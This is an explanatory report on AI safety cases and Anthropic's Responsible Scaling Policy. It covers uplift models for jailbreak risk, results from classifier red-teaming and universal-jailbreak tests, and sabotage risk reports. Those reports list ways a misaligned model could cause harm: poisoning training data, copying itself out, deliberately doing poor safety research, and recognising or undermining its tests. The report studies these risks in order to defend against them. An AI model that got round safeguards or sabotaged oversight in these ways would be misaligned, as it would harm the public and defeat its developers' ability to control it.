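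The red-teamers should be better than a typical novice at getting past the safeguards, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Contractors earn a bonus for succeeding, hold no shares in the company and may use any jailbreak a novice could find or buy.

A time is not yet a risk. Clymer and colleagues convert it with what they call an uplift model, whose core is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

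An attacker's chance of success grows with the time spent, and safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance. An attacker who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day from an unguarded model would take *r/Q* days. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time spent getting round them. Some attackers give up before then, so fewer succeed. The developer averages over how long attackers are willing to persist, then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist.

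In a simplified version with invented numbers, twenty people a year attempt an attack, those who persist to the end have a 5% chance of success, and each successful attack kills 100 people.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 4% | 0.04 | 4 |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 50% | 0.5 | 50 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 10% | 0.1 | 10 |

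The unguarded assistant adds 46 expected deaths a year and the guarded one adds 6. If the developer's limit were 10 a year, the safeguards would be good enough. But if getting round them took 30 days instead of 90, and 30% of attackers persisted for the resulting 60 days, the guarded assistant would add 26 deaths and exceed the limit. It would also exceed the limit, with 12 deaths, if getting round the safeguards still took 90 days but there were 40 attempts a year instead of 20.

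Red-teaming can improve the estimate of the days needed, but the number of attempts and the harm from each success come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is better than having none. They suggest choosing cautious values, though too much caution would produce false alarms. They also simplify by holding the number of attempts fixed, which may not be cautious, because a helpful assistant could tempt people who would never otherwise have tried.

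The time it takes to get round the safeguards also varies a great deal in practice. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested frontier models with widely accessible jailbreaks for weapons and cyber attacks. Some systems resisted the jailbreaks, others had numerous weaknesses, and several frontier models fell short of the group's minimal standard. A developer therefore cannot rely on another company's red-team results, even if the two companies' safeguards look similar on paper.

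### Keeping the argument up to date

After release, far more people look for holes in the safeguards than any developer could employ on a red team. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer keeps its red team working, feeds the team's new times into the model that forecasts risk, and acts before the forecast passes the limit. It allows itself a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

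To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any request. With the example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. But the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak attracts no extra attackers. A month is also far too slow for some attacks, which need only a few answers or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave this problem open.

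Different changes threaten an inability case. New tools or further training may carry the model beyond the allowance for improvement that Buhl and colleagues build in. A newly discovered type of attack may fall outside the risk scenarios. If the developer publishes the weights, the emergency procedure stops working, because nobody can take other people's copies offline. Laying out the claims separately lets the developer see which ones a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. In Barrett and colleagues' method, an unresolved objection to one claim leaves that claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. If new tests show that the model can give dangerous help, the developer has to replace the inability argument with one about safeguards.

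Developers have since taken up both approaches. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses an inability argument for models without dangerous abilities and an argument from mitigations for models that have them. Google's framework now calls for a safety case when a model reaches a CCL, and OpenAI has extended the idea to training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues the available forms of claim and argument, including claims that rest on a system's limited capability, claims that hold only under specific constraints, and arguments that infer safety by comparison.

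### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record gives little reason to trust an AI safety case that omits the practices behind it.

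Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are one part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers could not find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues would include earlier decisions, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data or to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

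They also fault the reasoning in particular papers. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues cite monitoring arrangements, a revision procedure and an emergency procedure as direct evidence for the claim about novel attacks, without arguing that these would together keep the risk acceptable. The criticism is fair. The seven-day timetable that Barrett and colleagues had already tried out shows why the missing argument matters, because writing down how fast each procedure must work makes clear how much the claim depends on people acting quickly.

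Instead of such shortcuts, Feakins and colleagues recommend ordinary tools of safety management. A developer would log each hazard and what it did about it, and name a person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. British practice is to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They also sketch their own safety case for CBRN misuse and for models that hide their aims, with evidence from development, deployment and after release. The sketch draws on existing research and does not assess a real system, so it shows how to organize the evidence but not whether the evidence would be strong enough.

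AI researchers can reply that nobody could yet meet the full standard. Engine designers understand an engine's parts and can often predict how a change will affect the whole. An AI developer can filter its training data but still has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, while engine hazards such as bird strikes don't adapt to an engine's design. Goemans and colleagues said in 2024 that a complete safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible, and Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument. They doubt that many of their field's quantitative methods will transfer to AI, and note that frontier AI has no settled industry standards to derive safety requirements from.

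The reply explains why AI safety cases lack precise risk figures, but it does not justify missing records. A company can log hazards, document its training decisions and name the person who accepted a risk without first solving any scientific problem.

Established practice has not always met its own standard either. Charles Haddon-Cave led a review after an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks, and Haddon-Cave (2017) later described a culture of "paper safety" in which contractors produced a great deal of paperwork for a plainly unsafe aircraft. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

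Ryan Greenblatt expects AI companies to produce bad safety cases too. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that asking researchers to show that a model is safe discourages them from looking for danger, particularly when the company would probably go ahead anyway. He would rather companies publish the evidence for and against risk, including incidents and broken commitments, and let independent experts comment on it.

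Greenblatt also gives the best objection to his own proposal. Companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. If they only have to report what they know, a lack of evidence may look like a reason to proceed, whereas under a safety case it is a reason to stop. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a failed safety case would make anyone stop them. As a compromise, he proposes that developers include a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can criticize it, and openly acknowledge when they can no longer make a convincing one.

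## Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's tests had not settled whether the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, and its policy required applying them in that case.

### The policy in force at the time

The September 2023 first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests chosen in advance, a three-month testing interval and a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer.

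Version 2, from October 2024, dropped the fixed buffer because Anthropic thought nobody could yet be confident how large it should be. Instead, staff would argue for each model that it was still far from the capability threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests to six months because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

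Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This was defined as either a gain on automated tests equivalent to four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment.

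In a comprehensive assessment, staff mapped the likely threats and looked for strong evidence that the model lacked the skills to carry them out. They had to test versions without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how far scores might rise before the next round. They put the findings in a Capability Report, where they had to argue that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether they had shown this. Before a release went ahead, the two shared the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they didn't need the consent of either.

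If the case failed, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would apply the ASL-3 protections and check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. Staff would then argue in a Safeguards Report that the protections met the standard, and the same two people would have to approve the report. If the protections were not ready, Anthropic could use equivalent interim measures, such as blocking some responses. If it could not do so, it would have to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

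The threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could have done with the online resources available in 2023. With this fixed baseline, a developer cannot discount a model's danger on the grounds that earlier models were already dangerous.

### The biology evidence

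Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold. The rest were rule-in tests, in which a high score shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with people.

The most informative result came from an uplift trial on planning. Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

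| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Uplift here is the score with the model divided by the score without it. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

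That caution is justified because, if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of about 2.9 times. With so few people in each group and margins of 13 points, a three-point difference could easily be chance. The trial also could not have reached the upper benchmark of fivefold uplift, however capable the model was, because when the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans from the other group give an uplift of only 4 times.

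Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. Anthropic acknowledged that a written exercise does not test access to materials, persistence or the kind of hands-on skill that Hong and colleagues tested in the laboratory.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's benchmark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% |
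| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Matching the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was an older model |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level in all four parts | Human level in three |

Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one long task and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

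Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long tasks, in the range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic nevertheless judged it below the threshold, citing its lower uplift in the trial and the red-teamers' finding that it resembled the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That judgment may well be right, but it depended on how staff weighed mixed evidence. An internal team did review and criticize the testers' report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

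Anthropic was more confident that neither model needed ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. On tests of advanced biology, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and an outside expert thought Opus 4 was unlikely to give specialists much help.

### How doubt shifted the burden of proof

Anthropic's rule required staff to show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, so noisy results, saturated benchmarks and disagreement among the tests all counted in favour of stronger protections. If the rule had required proof of danger, these weaknesses would have favoured release. Anthropic had foreseen in version 2.2 that it might be unable to rule out a risk long before it could show that a model was close to the threshold.

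The rule also saves time because, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. OpenAI made a comparable decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Google took a similar approach to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August.

Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready for Opus 4 because it had started preparing them after testing the previous model, Sonnet 3.7. That model was below the threshold, but its improvement on biology tasks persuaded Anthropic to prepare the protections for its next, most advanced model, whether or not they turned out to be needed. The early-warning tests worked in the sense that the trend from one model to the next gave Anthropic time to build safeguards, though the tests could not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

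Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections once the company could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic understated this requirement in its announcement, where it called the decision proactive and said the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. The company kept the option of removing the protections if later testing showed that the model did not need them.

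The approach's weak point is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. A developer that demands near-certainty will put safeguards on nearly every model and block some legitimate biologists' questions, while one that accepts weak evidence can clear a dangerous model. Version 2.2 set no level of confidence, so the decision depended heavily on the judgment of the two people who made it.

### Protections against misuse

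Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the written argument the policy required. It is nearly a real counterpart to the hypothetical safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues, but it sets no numerical limit on expected harm. Anthropic said it could not put a well-founded number on the risk.

The policy required the safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It explicitly rejected the stricter reading that it must block every route or stop every attempt.

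Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the main danger was a universal jailbreak that left the model's answers detailed and accurate. Before the ASL-3 protections, such jailbreaks were easy to find and use.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of language models that act as real-time classifiers. At launch they covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of permitted, prohibited and borderline uses and generated examples of each. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers afterwards to detect jailbreaks, pays up to $26,000 for a reported universal jailbreak, and hires firms to monitor forums and black markets. It exempts vetted customers who need answers the classifiers would block.

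The largest test of the method was a public challenge to get eight answers about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who obtained the first answer, only four obtained all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than 33. The answers that got through were usually less detailed than those of an unguarded model, partly because people moved on as soon as an answer passed. But the classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic could not assume they were as robust.

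Anthropic tested the release version mainly with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. On attacks saved from earlier red-teaming, the new system scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the older one. The classifiers therefore handle known attacks well, but these tests could not measure how long a determined person would need to invent a new one.

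Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help an attacker. It divided 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both others. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak did produce relevant answers but apparently lowered their quality, which is encouraging. However, a trial with such small groups could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

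Anthropic relies on quick repairs for jailbreaks that get through. In one experiment, it generated variations on attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on up to one day in five. It considered this tolerable because an attacker would need weeks of help. The argument is weaker if a novice could get a good plan in a day or two and carry it out without further help. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but left it out of its main analysis, though participants in its uplift trial had written their plans in two days.

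### The security standard and its late revision

ASL-3 also requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, including those by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It does not require protection against governments that specifically target the company. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to weights must give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a slow enough connection would give staff time to notice a theft.

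There is less public evidence for the security measures than for the classifiers. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, at the low end of the 5–10% it had expected to need. It listed certifications and said that outside auditors had suggested improvements to its initial design, but it published no results from simulated attacks.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights.

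Critics objected that a company should not lower a requirement just before having to meet it. They also pointed out that hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders may mean weaker protection against the criminals the standard is still meant to stop. People outside Anthropic cannot tell whether it would have met the old standard.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that the CBRN-3 danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights. The ASL-3 security standard also applies to models that automate AI research, but for those Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

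The first argument is reasonable for a model like Opus 4, but it doesn't explain the timing or account for the possibility that one stolen copy spreads to many people. The argument about research is less convincing, because a thief could use such a model to speed up a rival's AI development.

The new definition later caused a further dispute over whom the standard was meant to stop. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, yet kept its weights in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that executives at those companies could arrange a theft, though he thought they were unlikely to. An Anthropic employee replied that version 2.2 put this threat out of scope, since people at partner companies could count as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading exempted 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas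 he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, but could not explain why the definition, which appeared in a footnote, referred to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than to the weights themselves.

### Later Claude models

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved from fixed thresholds to periodic Risk Reports. The policy now has separate biology thresholds for known and novel weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely. In a later Risk Report, Anthropic listed the ASL-3 classifiers, monitoring and access controls among its protections against known weapons.

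Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that the model reached the lower threshold for the company's purposes. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

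## Anthropic's move from fixed thresholds to Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the central promise of the earlier versions. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before a model reached the next level. Under version 3, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every few months that assesses the catastrophic risk from its models taken together and explains why the company thinks it should continue.

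### Why Anthropic gave up the old rule

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic could apply safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

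Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections by itself at a reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. The top level of RAND's security scale is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considers this "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of its own policy.

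In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to abandon the promise, because the old rule already required stronger protections in cases of doubt. That worked for Claude Opus 4 because the protections were ready and affordable. The rule becomes unworkable when nobody can build the required protections, or when building them means falling behind less careful rivals, so the case for the rewrite rests mainly on cost and competition.

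### Company plans, industry recommendations and pauses

Version 3 covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

For known weapons, Anthropic's own plan is close to what it recommends for developers, and it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The two differ much more for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model. The developer's own staff, including the chief executive, should also be unable to misuse it. Anthropic thinks this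 would require security at roughly RAND's level 4. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment. The plan does not name a security level that Anthropic must reach.

A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, turns these plans into public goals. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress, though it says it will try not to lower goals just because it missed them. Some are easy to meet, such as launching the security research projects. Anthropic reported having done this by April 2026, when it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to build a method that finds jailbreaks as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed on 6 October 2026, almost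 three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor has poor protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to pausing.

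### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risk, though staff may have been using the model before that determination.

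For each danger, the report describes how the harm could occur, what the models can do and tend to do, which mitigations are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic then judges the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still give final approval.

If its decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to a danger other developers would create anyway, Anthropic must describe the competition and its own efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which previously only received such decisions, must also approve the report in that case. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

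Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would keep readers from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated research threshold. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must see almost the whole report. They may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

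Anthropic has revised version 3 four times.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause at any time |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Tied the novel-weapons threshold to replacing scarce, world-leading specialists |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again, let reports describe the position up to 30 days before publication, and limited the duty to share fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees |

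Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

### How Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely

Risk Reports grew out of earlier reports on a single danger, sabotage by Anthropic's own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models in use in the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report was practice for a requirement in version 2.2, under which Anthropic would have to argue that it had dealt with the risk from misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day as the pilot report.

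Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but found it increasingly hard to rule out confidently that it had, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it liked. It therefore wrote a sabotage report for the model and published it on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

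Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) applies the same approach to all four dangers. Its section on sabotage begins with an organization that relies on AI to write much of its critical code. A model there could distort the results of safety research, plant security flaws or influence decisions. It might do this because it pursues a dangerous goal, either persistently or only in certain situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

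Anthropic focuses on sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 50%, for instance from 2% to 3%. In that example, the expected harm from the sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the original risk, which is why Anthropic ranks it among its top concerns.

The likelihood depends on how much people delegate. Anthropic would consider such harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed the models' work, and highly plausible if models routinely worked like senior technical employees with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 was between these two cases. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, sometimes letting it run without a human operator. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but not with full reliability.

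Anthropic then makes four claims about the model:

- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests before release found no consistent dangerous goals and only limited misbehaviour in particular situations.
- The model was not capable enough to undermine those tests.
- It had limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces or to carry out long tasks alone.

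Anthropic cites security controls and monitoring as mitigations, including automated checks on how staff use its coding tool and on proposed code changes. It applies all of this evidence to eight ways a model could cause the harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company, or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It concludes that the overall risk of sabotage is "very low but not negligible".

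The argument depends heavily on the claim that the model could not undermine its tests. If it could, the reassuring results would mean little, because a model with dangerous goals might have produced them deliberately. Evidence of Opus 4.6's limited abilities supports the claim, but this kind of evidence will weaken as models improve. The inability arguments that other researchers have written for cyber risk have a similar weakness.

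### What changed by August

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* mainly considers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system identified only as Model 2. Anthropic replaced the four claims about sabotage with eight about misalignment more broadly. The new claims distinguish known misalignment from misalignment that testers may have missed, and dangerous goals that a model always has from those that appear only in certain contexts.

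The August claims are also more cautious. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, consistent misalignment that nobody has discovered. If one does, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies mostly on the alignment tests, but one listed limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but a model's opinion is weak evidence about whether its developer can trust models like it.

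Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment to "low" and its rating for automated research from "very low" to "low". By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its production software.

METR's short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a review on those terms is weaker than one the company cannot block. METR had much more access when it examined automated research.

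### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

There are two ways to meet the automated research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

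Twice the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so one year at double speed would give about the same.

Anthropic has struggled to define this threshold. In version 3.0, it set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress, so version 3.1 specified the rate of progress itself.

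Version 3.4 then excluded another case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic would not count this, since progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. The exclusion is a reasonable way to identify runaway growth, but it also made the threshold harder to meet, and it took effect only a week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic assessed its models in the August report.

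According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's evidence for the February report came from its own research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In its original review, METR (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up well before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own later tests and the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

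Surveys are unreliable partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3. A few very large estimates probably raised the mean. The post also notes that all of Anthropic's tests of research ability were close to saturation.

The amount of code staff produce is easier to measure but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

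Outside evaluators also depend on what the company gives them. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days.

### METR's November findings

METR's evaluators had access to a great deal of Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

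METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

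METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work.

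Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace. The faster trend becomes clear when unreleased models are included. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

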